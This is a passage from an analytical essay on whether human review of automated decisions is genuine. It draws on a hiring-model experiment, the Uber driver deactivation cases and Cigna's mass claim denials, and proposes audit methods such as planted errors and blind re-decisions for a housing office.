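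The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of the proceeds of a loan to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" models used neither.

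In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 worked without a model, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

In their conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals tended to favour women when they worked without a model. This tendency disappeared when they used the fair model. When they used the generic model, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

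The participants often overrode the model. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the fair and the generic models equally often, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. The paper concludes that they were averse to the algorithm rather than biased towards it. They departed from its advice partly to suit their own preferences, but the discriminatory advice still affected whom they chose.

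A manager who counted only disagreements would have approved of how independent these professionals seemed. The housing office could make the same mistake with an official who often reverses refusals, but mostly for applicants who remind her of herself.

The experiment provides less evidence about how review decays over time, because judging 12 pairs is very different from reviewing refusals for a year. The professionals also saw only a short table of characteristics and grades instead of a file, so they could not have found a letter that changed the case. In follow-up interviews, some of them asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right and for guidance on when to override the model.

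Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes, giving reviewers data on their own performance and letting them justify their overrides.

Some designers try to keep reviewers alert with warnings. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare withholding a model's uncertain predictions from the reviewer with showing them with a yellow flag. They think the flag is safer under UK discrimination law, but are unsure whether it improves decisions. They also cite evidence that people accept a model's advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the advice is correct.

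A flag of this kind would not have helped the woman with the late wages. It reports uncertainty in the model's prediction, and there was no uncertainty in the housing software's finding that her recorded income was above the limit.

### Two cases about Uber drivers

Uber has twice had to defend its account of how it deactivates drivers. In the first case, four drivers went to court after the company closed their accounts for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud. Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Its internal instructions required these employees to consider other facts besides the software's information.

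On paper this resembles the housing office's plan for flagged claims. But on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", overturning the lower court's decision on this point.

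The fourth driver's case went differently because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. That was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court found that Uber had not shown what the risk team contributed, not that the team had never opened the other three files. A company whose reviewers read carefully but write nothing down could lose in the same way. If Uber had produced a note for each driver saying which trips looked fraudulent and what else the employee had checked, the court would have had evidence to assess.

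The finding also affected who could get an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), criticises the court for limiting the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions, which gave the three drivers a right to this information but not the fourth. On that reading, a company benefits from an undetected sham review because it can present the decision as a human one and withhold the explanation.

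Uber had also argued that the information would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold all of it. In October 2023, according to Personnel Today, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to pay the drivers 584,000 euros for failing to comply. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

The second case began with a complaint from 171 drivers in France. The Dutch data protection authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

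The Dutch authority's decision covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the complaint, gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention". The Amsterdam court, by contrast, had considered a human review that seemed to contribute little.

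Uber denies this. It told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated decisions to deactivate drivers permanently. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

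The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for deactivation. It leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't measure how many drivers lost income. It does suggest that proper review of the low-rating cases would have taken little time, since at half an hour a file, someone could have read all 126 in 63 hours.

As with the housing office's payment stops, even a brief suspension can leave someone short of rent money before anyone reviews it.

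### Mass sign-off at a health insurer

Volume had a more obvious effect at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The system, PXDX, compared each test or procedure with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If they did not match, the claim went into a batch for a doctor to sign. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50 claims at a time. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

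One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A Cigna doctor signed a letter refusing payment because the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

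By the former employees' account, the doctor named on the first letter could not have explained why the patient's symptoms didn't justify the test, because she had never seen them. The second letter gave a reason only for the second doctor's decision.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. A spokesperson also called the report a "mischaracterization" in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In July 2023, the Associated Press (2023) reported a class action accusing Cigna of failing to examine each claim individually, which California law requires.

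Cigna would have received few complaints even if many of its refusals were wrong. It estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal. On that estimate, 285,000 of 300,000 refusals would stand without anyone looking at them again. The housing office likewise should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its officials are checking properly.

### The argument that compulsory review produces only a façade

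Opponents of compulsory review can use both companies as evidence. They can argue that if a law requires a person for thousands of decisions, organisations will supply someone who clicks to approve them without examining them. The people affected will get the same result somewhat later, with a signature that makes it look considered. They may be worse off, because a decision that passes as human can escape the safeguards that apply to automated ones. On this view, it would be more honest to let the software decide and give people a good way to object. The same objection can be raised against Italy's rule that a human must take final decisions about employment and the EU's rule on suspending platform workers.

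The objection is sound where the reviewer has nothing to contribute. A person who confirms that a courier's licence has expired will soon, understandably, be clicking without looking. Zerilli and colleagues go further in their guide and would bar people from interfering with a machine's output where the machine is clearly better at the task, because interference can make the results worse. But they would leave matters of empathy and judgment to people, and the hardship clause depends on both.

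Cost is a more serious difficulty. Doctors would have needed 25,000 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 300,000 refusals Cigna issued in two months. Alan Muney, who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

An insurer has options other than spending 25,000 hours reading claims or 100 hours clicking through them. According to Muney, before PXDX it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. An organisation that can't afford to examine a refusal can still grant the request, or settle a whole class of claims with a published rule. It will sometimes pay unnecessarily, but it won't tell people that a doctor considered their case when no doctor did.

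The criterion also requires far less review than the objection assumes. The housing office needs an official to examine 3,000 files a year, not 20,000, and the official has something to decide in each. The objection is strongest for the 4,000 refusals under the income rule, where officials will find nothing wrong in most files. If their review becomes a formality, the office would do better to have software detect letters and to write to applicants before refusing them.

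Abolishing the requirement would make it clearer that nobody had an answer for the woman about her letter, but it would not give her one. An organisation that keeps the requirement needs to know whether its reviewers are doing the work, and it can test this.

### Review time and reversals

The office's software probably already logs review times. If officials spend 40 seconds on each refusal under the income rule instead of six minutes, they will get through the year's 4,000 in 44 hours instead of 400. The manager should look at the shortest reviews as well as the average, and compare them with the length of the file, because nobody can read 12 pages in 15 seconds.

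A long review is only weak evidence that an official read the file, because they may have left it open while doing something else. Setting a minimum time would make the log of review times useless, since officials who don't read the file would wait before clicking. Recording which documents officials open is more informative, though they may open a document without reading it.

Many managers would next check the reversal rate, the share of recommendations that officials overturn. If officials reverse 20 of the 4,000 recommended refusals in a year, the rate is 0.5 per cent. Whether that rate is good depends on how many of the recommendations were wrong.

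| Wrong recommendations among the 4,000 (invented figures) | Reversals | Largest share officials can have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | All of them |
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 5 |
| 320 | 20 | 1 in 16 |

These shares are upper limits because some of the 20 reversals may have been mistakes. If 320 recommendations were wrong, at least 300 people were wrongly refused, even though an official had supposedly checked each refusal.

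A target for reversals would not help, because officials who had to overturn 5 per cent of refusals could pick files at random, or favour the applicants they liked, as some of the professionals in the European experiment seem to have done.

### Deciding cases again without the recommendation

To estimate how many recommendations are wrong, the office can have a second official decide a random sample of the cases again. She should see the file, but neither the software's recommendation nor her colleague's decision. If she examines 200 of the 4,000 cases and finds that 16 applicants should not have been refused, the error rate is 8 per cent, which would mean 320 wrong refusals in the whole group. Examining the 200 files at 25 minutes each takes about 83 hours.

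The estimate is uncertain because another 200 files would have given a slightly different number. A 95 per cent interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true figure about 95 times in 100. Here it runs from about 5 to 13 per cent, or roughly 200 to 500 wrong recommendations. The review is failing at either end of the range, because with 20 reversals officials caught at most one in ten wrong recommendations at the low end and one in 25 at the high end.

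Decisions that depend on judgment need more care, because two conscientious officials may disagree about the same hardship letter. The office should first measure how often two officials disagree when neither has seen a recommendation or the other's decision, and use that rate as a baseline.

It could then test whether the risk model's flags influence officials too much. Suppose officials who knew about the flags stopped 45 of 100 payments, while colleagues who read the same files without the flags would have stopped 20. If the totals of two officials working without the flags normally differ by only a few cases, the flags probably account for most of the gap. But the flags may have improved the officials' decisions, by pointing to a deposit that their colleagues overlooked. A third official should therefore read the files on which the two groups disagree before anyone concludes that the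 first group was careless.

### Planting errors

The office can also put files with known mistakes into the pile and count how many of the mistakes the officials find. For example, it could take a closed case, change the names and add a letter about late wages that the recommendation ignores. The file needs a hidden mark so that the software does not send a letter or a payment to anyone.

If officials catch 6 of 60 planted errors, their detection rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 20 per cent. Even at the top of that range, they miss four errors in five. If they caught one of only ten planted errors, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 2 to 40 per cent, too wide to distinguish a nearly worthless review from a mediocre one. At six minutes each, 60 test files add only six hours of work a year.

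The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the office is worried about. If most of the errors are incomes with an extra zero, officials will score well and may still overlook letters. The office also needs some test files with correct recommendations, because otherwise an official who reversed every recommendation would get a perfect score.

Officials should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. This may make them read more carefully, which is welcome as long as the tests continue. The results are better suited to judging the process than individuals, because two officials would see only about 30 planted errors each, and one who caught four could easily have been luckier than one who caught two.

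### Asking the reviewer to explain a case weeks later

An official could catch every planted error and still be unable to explain her decisions, so the office should also test whether she can explain them. It already has a colleague test her notes. About six weeks after a decision, a manager could also ask the official herself the question the applicant would most likely ask, such as why the late wages made no difference.

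A reviewer asked to explain a refusal should answer from her note before she opens the file. If the note records that two payslips named a different employer and that she rang the employer twice, she can explain the refusal, and the file will confirm it. If the note says only "evidence insufficient", she may reread the payslips and come up with a good reason on the spot. A manager who gave her the file at the start would not notice that she found this reason only after the decision.

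An official's confident explanation of a decision is, by itself, poor evidence of how she made it. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people readily explained choices they had not made. If the officials have agreed in general to being tested this way, the manager could occasionally show an official one of her own decisions with the result reversed and ask her to explain it. If she fluently defends refusing a payment that she had granted, she is not reporting how she decided.

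### When the review fails its tests

If the checks show that officials miss nine errors in ten, the office should stop telling applicants that an official has reviewed their case. Until it has fixed the review, it should treat these refusals as automated and provide the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. A public authority has a further reason to act quickly because, according to Zerilli and colleagues, uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches UK administrative law, which requires officials to exercise their discretion themselves.

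The office also has to find the 300 or more people it wrongly refused. If the same officials reviewed the 3,980 refusals again at six minutes each, they would need 398 hours and would probably still miss most of the errors. Software could instead pick out every file that contains a letter, and someone with enough time could read those first. The office should write to the other applicants, tell them which income figure it used and invite them to ask for a new decision.
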